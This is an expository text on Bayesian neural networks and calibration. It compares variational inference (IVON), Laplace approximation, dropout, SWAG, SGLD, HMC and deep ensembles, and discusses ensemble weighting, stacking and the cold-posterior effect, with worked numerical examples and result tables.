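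For years, variational inference was hard to use on large networks. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) list several proposed explanations, including noisy gradients, poor priors and problems with the posterior temperature. Their optimizer, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), trains a diagonal Gaussian with nearly the same amount of computation as Adam, a standard optimizer. They used it to train networks of up to 773 million parameters from scratch.

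IVON doesn't learn $\sigma_i$ by a separate gradient. It keeps a running estimate $h_i$ of the curvature of the average loss for each parameter and sets

$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h_i + \delta)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the weight decay, which acts as the prior, and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and $h_i + \delta = 0.01$, $\sigma_i$ is 0.045. If the curvature is 100 times higher, $\sigma_i$ is 0.0045. Parameters that the data determine precisely get little random variation.

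The curvature estimate costs almost nothing, because IVON obtains it from the gradient $g_i$ that it already has:

$$\hat h_i = g_i \,\frac{\theta_i - m_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the loss has slope $b$ and curvature $c$ in this parameter, then $g_i = b + c\,(\theta_i - m_i)$. Multiplying $g_i$ by $(\theta_i - m_i)/\sigma_i^2$ and averaging over draws removes $b$ and leaves $c$. Individual estimates of $c$ are noisy and can be negative, so IVON averages them over many steps and adds a small correction that keeps $h_i$ positive. It then moves each mean by the averaged gradient divided by $h_i + \delta$.

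Most settings carry over from ordinary training. Shen and colleagues recommend starting $h_i$ between 0.01 and 1, since lower values can make training unstable and higher ones can give poor results. The curvature average should change very slowly, for example by keeping 99.995% of its old value at each step. One random draw per step is often enough.

Shen and colleagues report results for IVON's mean parameters used as a single network and for the average of 64 networks drawn from $q$. The comparison separates the effect of averaging from that of the different training method. These are the ECEs, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for reference:

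| Data | Network | SGD | IVON, mean only | IVON, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreResNet-110 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.030 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| TinyImageNet | PreResNet-110 | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.049 |

Averaging accounted for most or all of the improvement over SGD in four of the five rows, and the training method accounted for nearly all of it in the last row. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaging cut ECE by 0.131 but raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, so lower confidence must account for most of the change. The table compares networks that weren't recalibrated, so it doesn't show whether temperature scaling of the SGD network would have worked as well.

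### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. Near the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, the slope of the negative log posterior is about zero, so its shape depends mainly on its curvature matrix $H$:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

This is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. A parameter with a curvature of 25 and no correlation with the others has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$.

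The full matrix is too large to store for most networks. For a network with 11 million parameters, it has $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ entries, or about 480 terabytes at four bytes each. Practitioners instead keep only its diagonal, approximate each layer's block as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, or treat only the last layer as uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg consider the last-layer versions the most practical.

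Drawing networks from this Gaussian often produces bad classifiers, a failure known as underfitting. For example, suppose a network's output is the product $ab$ of two parameters, the correct output on the training data is 1, and training ends at $a = b = 1$. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount $t$ changes the output to $(1+t)(1-t) = 1 - t^2$. The loss is almost flat in this direction near the trained point, so the Gaussian is wide in that direction. A draw can therefore land at $t = 2$, where the output is $-3$ and the network no longer fits the data.

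Linearization avoids the problem. It replaces the network with a first-order approximation around the trained parameters:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, \theta) = f(x, \hat\theta) + J(x)\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

Here $f$ is the vector of logits and $J(x)$ contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each parameter. In the example, the linearized output is $1 + (a - 1) + (b - 1)$, which stays at 1 for every $t$. The curvature and the predictions now come from the same model. The whole procedure has four steps:

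1. Train one network with weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior.
2. Pass over the training data once more to compute the chosen approximation of $H$.
3. Choose the width of the prior, for example by log loss on held-out data.
4. For a new input, compute the logits and their covariance $J(x)\,H^{-1} J(x)^\top$, and average the softmax over that Gaussian by sampling or a formula such as MacKay's.

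The method leaves the trained network unchanged, so a builder can add it to a network already in use. The last-layer version needs only one pass through most of the network for each prediction. Like variational inference with a Gaussian, the method covers the region around one solution.

### Confidence far from the data

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive signals unchanged and set negative ones to zero. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space. If an input moves away from the training data along a straight line, it eventually stays in one region, where the logits usually grow linearly with distance. The confidence of a single network then tends to 1, even though there is no training data nearby.

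Agustinus Kristiadi, Matthias Hein and Philipp Hennig showed in 2020 that a Gaussian posterior over just the last layer prevents this. Their paper's title is *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. The argument follows from MacKay's formula. At a large distance $s$, both the average logit and its standard deviation grow in proportion to $s$. If they are $\mu s$ and $\tau s$, the averaged confidence is

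$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu s}{\sqrt{1 + \pi \tau^2 s^2/8}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}}\right) \quad \text{as } s \to \infty$$

With $\mu = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, the single network's confidence at $s = 10$ differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. The averaged confidence at $s = 10$ is 0.959, and it never exceeds 0.961 at any $s$. With $\tau = 2$, the limit is 0.831.

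The result guarantees that confidence stays below a ceiling less than 1, but not that it matches the network's accuracy. A network that reaches a ceiling of 0.96 is still badly overconfident if it is right half the time, and the formula does not include accuracy. The result also concerns inputs very far from the training data, so it gives little reason to expect better calibration on ordinary test images.

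A more extreme version of the linearized approach allows only parameter changes that leave every training prediction the same. It places a Gaussian over the null space of the stacked derivatives $J(x)$, which is the set of directions $v$ for which $J(x)\,v = 0$ at every training input $x$. This Gaussian is the exact posterior of the linearized model if the trained network fits the data perfectly and the assumed noise shrinks to zero.

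For example, suppose the output is $a + bx$ and the only training example is at $x = 1$. Raising $a$ by $t$ and lowering $b$ by $t$ leaves the output at $x = 1$ unchanged, but changes it by $-0.1t$ at $x = 1.1$ and by $-2t$ at $x = 3$. The sampled models therefore give the same output at the training point, and their outputs differ more the farther $x$ is from it.

The null space of a large network is too big to store, but a sampler can work through the training set in batches. It draws a random change to the parameters, removes the part that would alter the first batch's predictions, does the same for the next batch, and cycles through the batches until the change barely affects the predictions on any of them. Two limitations matter for calibration. The samples barely disagree on test inputs whose predictions depend on the parameters in much the same way as those of training inputs, so they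 barely reduce the single network's overconfidence there. Also, the right width for the Gaussian can only be determined with held-out data, because a wider Gaussian fits the training data just as well.

### Dropout and SWAG

Dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step, to stop the network from relying too heavily on any of them. The network normally uses all its units for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2016, keeps the random switching during prediction and averages the results of $M$ passes. It needs only one trained network and almost no new code. Gal and Ghahramani interpreted the random networks as draws from a variational approximation to the posterior.

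Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubt that dropout can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference when the builder fixes the dropout rate in advance, because any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the data. If each weight is dropped with probability 0.1 and otherwise scaled up to preserve its average, its standard deviation is always a third of its size, whereas a posterior would narrow as the training set grew. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks that share parameters. In practice, the dropout rate controls how much the members disagree, and the builder should tune it on held-out data.

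Stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG), which Wesley Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, fits a Gaussian to parameters saved during training. After the network has nearly converged, SWAG continues training with a fairly high, constant learning rate and saves the parameters after each epoch. It uses the saved vectors to estimate the Gaussian's mean and the variance of each parameter, and usually uses the last 20 to estimate some of the correlations. It then draws networks from this Gaussian and averages their predictions. A higher learning rate makes the saved parameters vary more and widens the Gaussian, so the spread depends partly on a setting unrelated to the posterior. MultiSWAG repeats the procedure from several random starts to cover several solutions.

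### Sampling with noisy gradients

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods fit no Gaussian. They move through parameter space by random steps designed so that, in the long run, the time spent in each region is proportional to its posterior probability. The simplest version for large data sets is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011. Let $U(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta \mid D) - \log p(\theta)$. Each step is

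$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\widehat{\nabla U}(\theta) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\widehat{\nabla U}$ is the gradient estimated from a small batch, and $\xi$ is a vector of standard normal noise. The gradient pulls the network towards a good fit and the noise keeps it from settling. The builder discards an initial stretch, called the burn-in, then saves a network at regular intervals and averages the predictions of the saved networks.

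Izmailov and colleagues point out two sources of bias. The method doesn't check its steps against the exact posterior, and the random choice of batches adds noise of its own. Both effects show up in a calculation for one parameter. If the posterior is normal with variance 1, and batch sampling adds variance $v$ to the gradient, the samples settle at a variance of

$$\frac{1 + \eta v/2}{1 - \eta/2}$$

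With $v = 10$, the sampler's variance is 1.58 for a step size of 0.1 and 1.06 for a step size of 0.01. Smaller steps reduce the error, but the sampler then takes about 100 steps instead of 10 to reach a position largely independent of its earlier one. A distribution that is too wide pushes the averaged prediction towards underconfidence.

Later versions add momentum, which carries the sampler further between saved networks, or vary the step size in cycles, using large steps to reach a new region and small ones to sample it more accurately. Other versions rescale the steps to suit the local shape of the posterior. *Scalable Stochastic Gradient Riemannian Langevin Dynamics in Non-Diagonal Metrics* (2023) compares several such rescalings on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Every sampler was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of about 96% and an accuracy of about 98%. The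 ranking of the samplers by ECE also changed between MNIST and CIFAR-10, so these results give little reason to choose one over another for its calibration.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the parameters as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is $U(\theta)$. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a random momentum $r$ from a standard normal distribution.
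2. Simulate the particle's motion for a fixed time, in many small steps that each use the gradient of $U$ over the whole training set.
3. Accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}})$, where $E = U(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r \rVert^2$. Otherwise stay at the old position.

Exact motion would conserve the energy $E$, so any change in $E$ comes from errors in the simulation. The third step corrects for these errors, and the samples approach the true posterior if the run is long enough. Each small step of the simulation requires a full pass over the training data.

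Izmailov and colleagues tested how a nearly exact Bayesian ensemble behaves. They used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and another kind of network on IMDB film reviews. They replaced batch normalization because it makes an example's prediction depend on the other examples in its batch. They also left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images, because it has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. All methods trained on the same 40,960 images and sampled or approximated the posterior that Bayes' rule gives, at a temperature of 1.

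On CIFAR-10, each HMC iteration took 70,248 small steps. Each of three chains discarded 50 iterations as burn-in and kept 240, which gave 720 sampled networks in total. The computation was equivalent to about 61 million epochs of ordinary training, compared with 500 for a single network and 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks. HMC ran on 512 Google TPU chips and needed about an hour per sample.

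The table compares the methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Agreement is the share of images for which a method and HMC predict the same label. The probability gap is the total variation distance between a method's predictions and HMC's, averaged over the images. For each image, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the ten labels. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

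| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Probability gap | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | Underconfident |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | Very overconfident |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | Slightly underconfident |
| Diagonal Gaussian, 50 samples | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | Slightly underconfident |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | Underconfident, much like HMC |

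On all three data sets, HMC had the best accuracy and log loss, and the single network had the worst ECE. The other methods, including HMC, had similar ECEs. On the film reviews, a shorter HMC run of 80 samples had an accuracy of 86.6% and an ECE of 0.029, and two other priors gave ECEs of 0.024 and 0.025.

This is strong evidence that Bayesian averaging can beat a single network trained on the same data, but weaker evidence about the networks people use in practice, because the single network was trained without augmentation, which normally makes image classifiers considerably more accurate.

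The most faithful approximation was not the best calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble and the diagonal Gaussian had the best calibration, even though the diagonal Gaussian was further from HMC's predictions than any other ensemble tested. The diagonal Gaussian also did particularly well on CIFAR-100. HMC's underconfidence resembles the three-label example, in which the prior allowed for more ambiguous cells than existed. CIFAR images mostly have clear labels, so a model whose prior allows for more ambiguity would also be underconfident, although Izmailov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

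One proposed explanation for how the ensemble avoids overconfidence even with very wide priors is that its sampled networks disagree. Wide priors favour large weights and therefore extreme predictions, so nearly every sampled network may be highly overconfident. On some test images, samples from a single chain gave the true label probabilities that swung between near 1 and near 0. The average of such predictions can be well calibrated.

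Even HMC samples the posterior only approximately. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within them, using a ratio that is close to 1 if all chains sample the same distribution. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. For some parameters it was very large, so the chains had not explored the same regions of parameter space, even though their predictions mostly matched. No test can rule out that all the chains missed an important region. Izmailov and colleagues recommend HMC as a standard for judging methods that need less computation, not for practical use. Predictions from the HMC samples were also poor on corrupted images.

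### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble needs no sampler and no new loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give this recipe:

1. Choose the number of members. Their default is five.
2. Give each member different random starting parameters.
3. Train each member separately on the whole training set, in a different random order, with cross-entropy or another proper scoring rule.
4. Average the members' probabilities with equal weights.

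They also suggest optional adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs with small changes chosen to raise the loss. An older way to make ensemble members differ is to train each one on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In their experiments, resampling made the results worse, and different random starts made the members differ enough without it.

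The members train independently, so five machines can train five members in the time it takes to train one. But total computation, storage and the work per prediction all grow with the number of members. The method also doesn't control how much the members disagree, so the averaged ensemble can be overconfident or, like the LeNet ensembles that Wu and Gales tested, clearly underconfident. Users therefore have to check its calibration on held-out data.

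### Do deep ensembles approximate the posterior?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. They noted that Bayesian averaging gradually selects one network, while an ensemble combines several, which should work better if no single network is correct. Masegosa later expressed this limitation of Bayesian averaging as a theorem.

Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles do approximate the posterior, because it concentrates around parameter vectors that fit the data well, and separately trained networks are a sample of such vectors. A Gaussian around one solution includes many networks with nearly the same predictions, while a deep ensemble covers several solutions that predict differently. The HMC comparison partly supports this view. The deep ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than the diagonal Gaussian's were, and about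 as close as SGLD's, and both of those methods are usually called Bayesian.

A deep ensemble can be closer to the posterior than another approximation without being a sample from it. Suppose the posterior puts 90% of its probability around one solution and 10% around another, and training from random starts reaches each equally often. If the solutions give a label probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40, the posterior average is 0.895, but the deep ensemble's average approaches 0.675 as members are added. How often training reaches a solution depends on the starting distribution and the optimizer, neither of which appears in Bayes' rule. The ensemble also ignores the posterior's spread around each solution.

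Veit Wild and colleagues analysed an idealized form of training and similarly concluded that ensembles are not Bayesian unless the members train together, with an extra term in the loss that rewards diversity (discussed in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025). The training method can also bring an ensemble closer to the posterior. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) used the same kind of network as the HMC study and found that 50 networks trained with dropout, each with one random set of units switched off at prediction time, matched HMC more closely than an ordinary deep ensemble.

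Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues take a third position, that deep ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging with a prior learned from the data. Choosing a prior in this way is called empirical Bayes. A common criterion is to choose the prior $\pi$ under which the observed data are most probable:

$$p_\pi(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi}\bigl[p(D \mid \theta)\bigr] \;\le\; \max_\theta\, p(D \mid \theta)$$

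The average likelihood under a prior cannot exceed the maximum likelihood, so the best possible prior puts all its probability on parameter vectors that maximize the likelihood. These vectors all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. If training finds $M$ such vectors, averaging their predictions with equal weights gives an exact Bayesian prediction under one of the best priors. Wild and colleagues assumed a prior fixed in advance, so this doesn't contradict their result.

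The mathematics is correct but offers little reassurance about calibration. A prior with all its probability on one maximizer meets this criterion equally well, so by this argument a single network trained to the maximum is just as Bayesian as an ensemble. Any unequal weighting of the members would also qualify. Exact Bayesian predictions are guaranteed to be calibrated only if the true parameters are a random draw from the prior, so the guarantee does not support a prior built afterwards from the training data. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede that such a prior may be too strong, because it makes Bayesian inference trivial, and suggest that spreading some probability around the maximizers might improve the uncertainty estimates.

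The argument also assumes that training reaches the maximum of the likelihood. If a network can classify every training example correctly, no maximum exists unless something limits the size of its parameters, because larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss. In practice, either training of the ensemble members stops while the loss could still fall, or weight decay limits their parameters.

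A deep ensemble never computes a posterior probability for any of its members, so its successes do not show that weighting networks by the posterior improves calibration. The gain may come from higher accuracy. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe two studies by Taiga Abe and colleagues, which found that a single larger network as accurate as an ensemble also had equally good uncertainty estimates. A fault in deep ensembles also does not necessarily extend to other methods. In *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025), five-member deep ensembles had the best accuracy and log loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but consistently higher ECEs than networks refined by sequential Monte Carlo. This sampling method moves a population of networks towards the posterior and reweights them as it goes.

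The IVON comparison is more direct evidence for averaging over an approximate posterior, because the single network and the ensemble come from the same training run, but it covers only one solution. The HMC study comes closest to testing the posterior itself. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble was better calibrated than the HMC samples, which represent the posterior more faithfully.

### Computing costs

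A clinic that trains a classifier once and uses it for years may care more about the computation needed for each prediction than for training. Most of these methods need $M$ passes through a network per prediction instead of one. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied ways to avoid repeated passes on small embedded processors. One method propagates a mean and a variance for every signal through the network in a single pass, assuming that weights and signals are Gaussian. It ran several orders of magnitude faster than a simple implementation of sampling. Another method shares all layers but the last among the ensemble members and trains the separate last layers to make different predictions. This was the fastest method Klein tested, but its members can differ only in how they use the same features.

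In the table, $M$ is the number of networks averaged. Training compute is relative to one ordinary network, and memory is the number of parameter-sized vectors needed for predictions. The SGLD and HMC figures come from Izmailov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, but either method could be used with fewer saved networks.

| Method | Training cost | Memory | Passes per prediction | Separate solutions covered |
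|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal Gaussian (IVON) | About 1 | 2 | $M$ | 1 |
| Laplace, last layer | 1, plus one pass over the data | 1, plus a last-layer covariance | About 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | About 1 | 1 | $M$ | 1 |
| SWAG | 1, plus extra epochs | About 20 | $M$ | 1 |
| SGLD, one chain | 20 | 900 | 900 | 1 or more |
| HMC, three chains | About 120,000 | 720 | 720 | Several |
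| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ | Up to $M$ |

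## Weighting and averaging the networks

Small differences in training loss become very large differences in posterior density, so weighting a fixed set of networks by the posterior can give one network nearly all the weight. Equal weights are the usual choice, both for posterior samples and for deep ensembles. Confidence also depends on the width of the posterior, the number of networks, and whether the ensemble averages their probabilities or their logits.

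### Implicit and explicit weights

One way to apply the posterior is to draw the members from it and average them equally. A region with 90% of the posterior probability then supplies about 90% of the members, so it gets the right weight without any calculation. The other way is to start with a fixed set of networks, such as a deep ensemble, and weight each by its posterior density:

$$w_m \;\propto\; e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta_m \mid D)}\, p(\theta_m)$$

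Networks sampled from the posterior should not also be weighted in proportion to its density, because the average is then effectively over the square of the posterior, which is too narrow.

Explicitly weighting networks by their posterior density can effectively reduce an ensemble to a single network. Suppose two networks have equal prior density and mean training losses of 0.010 and 0.011 over 50,000 examples. Their total losses are 500 and 550, a difference of 50 nats (units of natural logarithm). The ratio of their weights is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the ensemble's predictions are almost identical to the first network's and just as overconfident. A difference of 0.001 in mean loss could easily come from the random order of the training examples. To keep the weights within a factor of 10 of each other, the mean losses would have to agree to within about 0.00005.

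Proper weights depend on the volume of parameter space around each solution as well as the density, since a broad peak can hold more probability than a taller, narrow one. For a Gaussian peak, the volume is proportional to the product of the standard deviations in all independent directions. If both networks have a million parameters and the second network's peak is 0.005% wider in every direction, its volume is larger by a factor of $1.00005^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about $e^{50}$, which cancels the difference in density. If the peak were 0.01% wider, the second network would get nearly all the weight.

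Counting the volume therefore makes the weights depend on a quantity that no practical approximation can estimate accurately enough, rather than balancing them. A sampler avoids the calculation because it spends more time in larger regions.

### Averaging over models and combining them

Even correct posterior weights are not designed to produce the best ensemble. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls Bayesian averaging "soft model selection". The weights express uncertainty about which single model is correct, a limitation that Wilson and Izmailov concede.

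Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each candidate model predicts "o" inside one circle. An equal vote of the three models is always right. As the training set grows, Bayesian averaging moves its weight to the model that fits slightly better than the other two, so its accuracy falls. Minka notes that this happens even if two models have error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

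One model can get nearly all the weight long before there is enough data to tell which model is better. Suppose those two models make errors independently, and the likelihood gives a 20% probability that a label differs from a model's prediction. In 1,000 examples, exactly one model is right on about 320, and each of these multiplies the odds in that model's favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4. By chance alone, one model will typically be right on about 18 more of these examples than the other, which gives a weight ratio of $4^{18}$, or about $7 \times 10^{10}$. The better model's expected lead is only 0.1 examples, so which model gets the weight is almost random.

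Minka's remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to combinations of models. The candidates are then all possible weightings of the three circles, and the posterior converges on the equal vote. For neural networks, this requires inferring every member's parameters together with the ensemble weights, which takes too much computation for large ensembles.

Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, extend Minka's argument to neural networks using the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The theorem applies to a model with a fixed number of parameters, in which different parameters always give different predictions. As the number of training examples $n$ grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, and its standard deviations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The ensemble members therefore become more alike, and their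 errors are less likely to cancel.

Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because swapping hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. Hauptvogel and Igel concede that the limit may matter little for very flexible networks, but they still expect posterior samples to behave similarly with finite data. The HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues are evidence against this, because their predictions differed sharply on some images. The argument is stronger against explicit weights than against averaging posterior samples.

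### Equal, Bayesian and optimized weights compared

Hauptvogel and Igel compared three kinds of ensemble. The first was a deep ensemble with equal weights. The second used the same networks, with weights chosen to minimize a PAC-Bayesian bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). This bound is an upper limit on the error rate on new data, and it holds with a stated probability. The third kind was Bayesian ensembles, for which they used other researchers' published results.

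The bound uses the tandem loss $L_{ij}$, the share of examples that members $i$ and $j$ both get wrong. Let $W$ be the total weight of the members that are wrong on a random example. A weighted majority vote fails only if $W \ge 1/2$, which implies $4W^2 \ge 1$, so

$$\text{error rate of the vote} \;\le\; 4\,\mathbb{E}[W^2] \;=\; 4 \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j L_{ij}$$

The full bound adds terms for the limited amount of held-out data and for moving away from equal weights. A simpler bound, based only on the members' average error rate, favours putting all the weight on the best member. The tandem loss is also lower when members make different mistakes. If two networks have error rates of 10% and 11% and are both wrong on the same 4% of examples, the bound without the extra terms is lowest with weights of 0.54 and 0.46, respectively.

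The experiments covered IMDB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs. The table shows accuracy, with the number of networks in brackets:

| Data | Network | Best single network | Equal weights | Optimized weights | Published Bayesian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN-LSTM | 85.3% | 87.1% (40) | 87.2% (40) | 87.0% (7) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 91.8% | 93.8% (24) | 93.8% (24) | 93.6% (27) |
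| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 94.3% | 95.6% (20) | 95.6% (20) | 95.5% (10) |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 96.1% | 96.7% (24) | 96.7% (24) | 96.7% (10) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 74.5% | 79.4% (24) | 79.3% (24) | 78.1% (10) |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 79.8% | 83.0% (24) | 83.0% (24) | 82.8% (10) |
| EyePACS | ResNet-50 | 89.5% | 91.0% (8) | 91.0% (8) | 90.9% (5) |

Every ensemble beat the single network, but how the networks were weighted made almost no difference. The comparison between deep and Bayesian ensembles is not exact, because most of the deep ensembles had more members and the training environments differed. The optimized weights had an advantage over equal weights, because Hauptvogel and Igel fitted them on half of the test data and measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves.

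Weights mattered more when the members varied in quality. Hauptvogel and Igel also added earlier checkpoints from each training run to the ensembles. With equal weights, this lowered the ResNet-110 ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.4% to 78.0%, but with optimized weights accuracy stayed at 79.3%. On IMDB, they trained eight networks with a learning rate that repeatedly fell and restarted. The optimized ensemble's accuracy was 74.1% with only the last checkpoint of each network and 87.4% with ten checkpoints from each.

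Optimizing the weights also tightened the guarantee, although it remained loose. For the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.3%, while the measured accuracy was 93.8%.

These results concern accuracy. Hauptvogel and Igel accept that Bayesian averaging can improve calibration, but don't report calibration error for any of the three approaches. Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal calibration, because weights can change confidence without changing decisions. If two members give a label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, equal weights give a confidence of 0.795, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.951. The tandem loss doesn't measure this difference because it counts only right and wrong votes.

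### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined prediction best on held-out data. With log loss as the criterion, it solves

$$\min_{w} \; -\sum_{i} \log \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_m), \qquad w_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m w_m = 1$$

Stacking takes the logarithm after summing over members, so it scores the average prediction, whereas posterior weights depend on how well each member does alone.

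Suppose there are 1,000 held-out cases. On half of them, network 1 gives the true label a probability of 0.90 and network 2 gives it 0.30. On the other half, network 1 gives 0.30 and network 2 gives 0.89. Their average log losses are 0.655 and 0.660 per case, a difference of 5.6 nats over all 1,000 cases. Weighting by likelihood would favour network 1 by about 270 to 1, and the log loss would stay near 0.655. Stacking would give the networks weights of 0.504 and 0.496, which would lower the log loss to 0.515.

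Unlike the tandem loss, log loss penalizes poor confidence as well as wrong decisions, but stacking still doesn't guarantee calibration. Because the weights add up to one, an average of calibrated members is still underconfident wherever the members differ. The builder may need to apply temperature scaling afterwards, and needs separate data to test the result.

Hauptvogel and Igel's results suggest that unequal weights add little accuracy when the members come from the same training recipe. Stacking is more promising when the members have different designs, as in the combination where Wu and Gales found that LeNet's low confidence lowered the average.

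### Posterior temperature

The posterior temperature $T$ makes the posterior narrower or wider before any averaging takes place. It is unrelated to the number that divides the logits in temperature scaling. The adjusted posterior is

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; \bigl[\,p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,\bigr]^{1/T}$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 1$. A cold posterior has $T < 1$ and a warm one has $T > 1$. Setting $T = 0.1$ has the same effect as including ten copies of every training example and raising the prior to the tenth power. If the posterior is Gaussian, its variance is multiplied by $T$. As $T$ approaches zero, the posterior concentrates at its highest peak.

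Cooling usually raises confidence because it reduces disagreement among the networks. In the earlier example of a logit with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, cooling to $T = 0.1$ raises the averaged confidence from 0.845 to 0.877, close to the single network's 0.881.

In variational inference, researchers often set the temperature indirectly by putting a weight $\beta$ on the KL term:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\theta \mid D)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\theta)\bigr)$$

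This version applies the temperature to the likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of the losses over the training set, $\beta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule and $T = \beta$. Much deep-learning code uses the average loss instead, which divides the first term by the number of examples $N$. Bayes' rule then requires $\beta = 1/N$, and $T = \beta N$. Setting $\beta = 1$ with an average loss over 50,000 examples gives $T = 50{,}000$. The whole training set then has the weight of a single example, and the approximate posterior stays close to the prior.

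This ambiguity makes published settings risky to copy. Huang and colleagues trained on 45,000 images with $\beta = 0.00035$. Their equations use a summed loss, which would make the posterior extremely cold. If their code averages the loss, the same setting gives a warm posterior, with $T \approx 16$. A builder should check how the code computes the loss before reusing a value of $\beta$.

### The cold-posterior effect

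Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that networks sampled at temperature $T = 1$ predicted worse than one ordinary network. They sampled a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a text network on IMDB using noisy gradients. The ResNet ensemble was 88.2% accurate at $T = 1$, compared with 92.2% for the single network. Temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy and log loss considerably, and at $T = 0.0001$ the ensemble beat the single network. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also reduced ECE and the Brier score on both data sets.

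Hauptvogel and Igel took Bayesian accuracies of 93.6% for the ResNet and 87.0% for IMDB from this work. These must come from cold posteriors, since the accuracies at $T = 1$ were only 88.2% and 82.0%. At $T = 0.0001$, the sampler adds so little noise that it is close to ordinary training with a cyclical learning rate. A good result at that temperature is evidence for averaging several networks, but not for the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.

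Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors. One sampler ran at $T = 1/\sqrt{n}$ because of a programming mistake, and variational studies used KL weights from 1/2 down to 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at $T = 1$.

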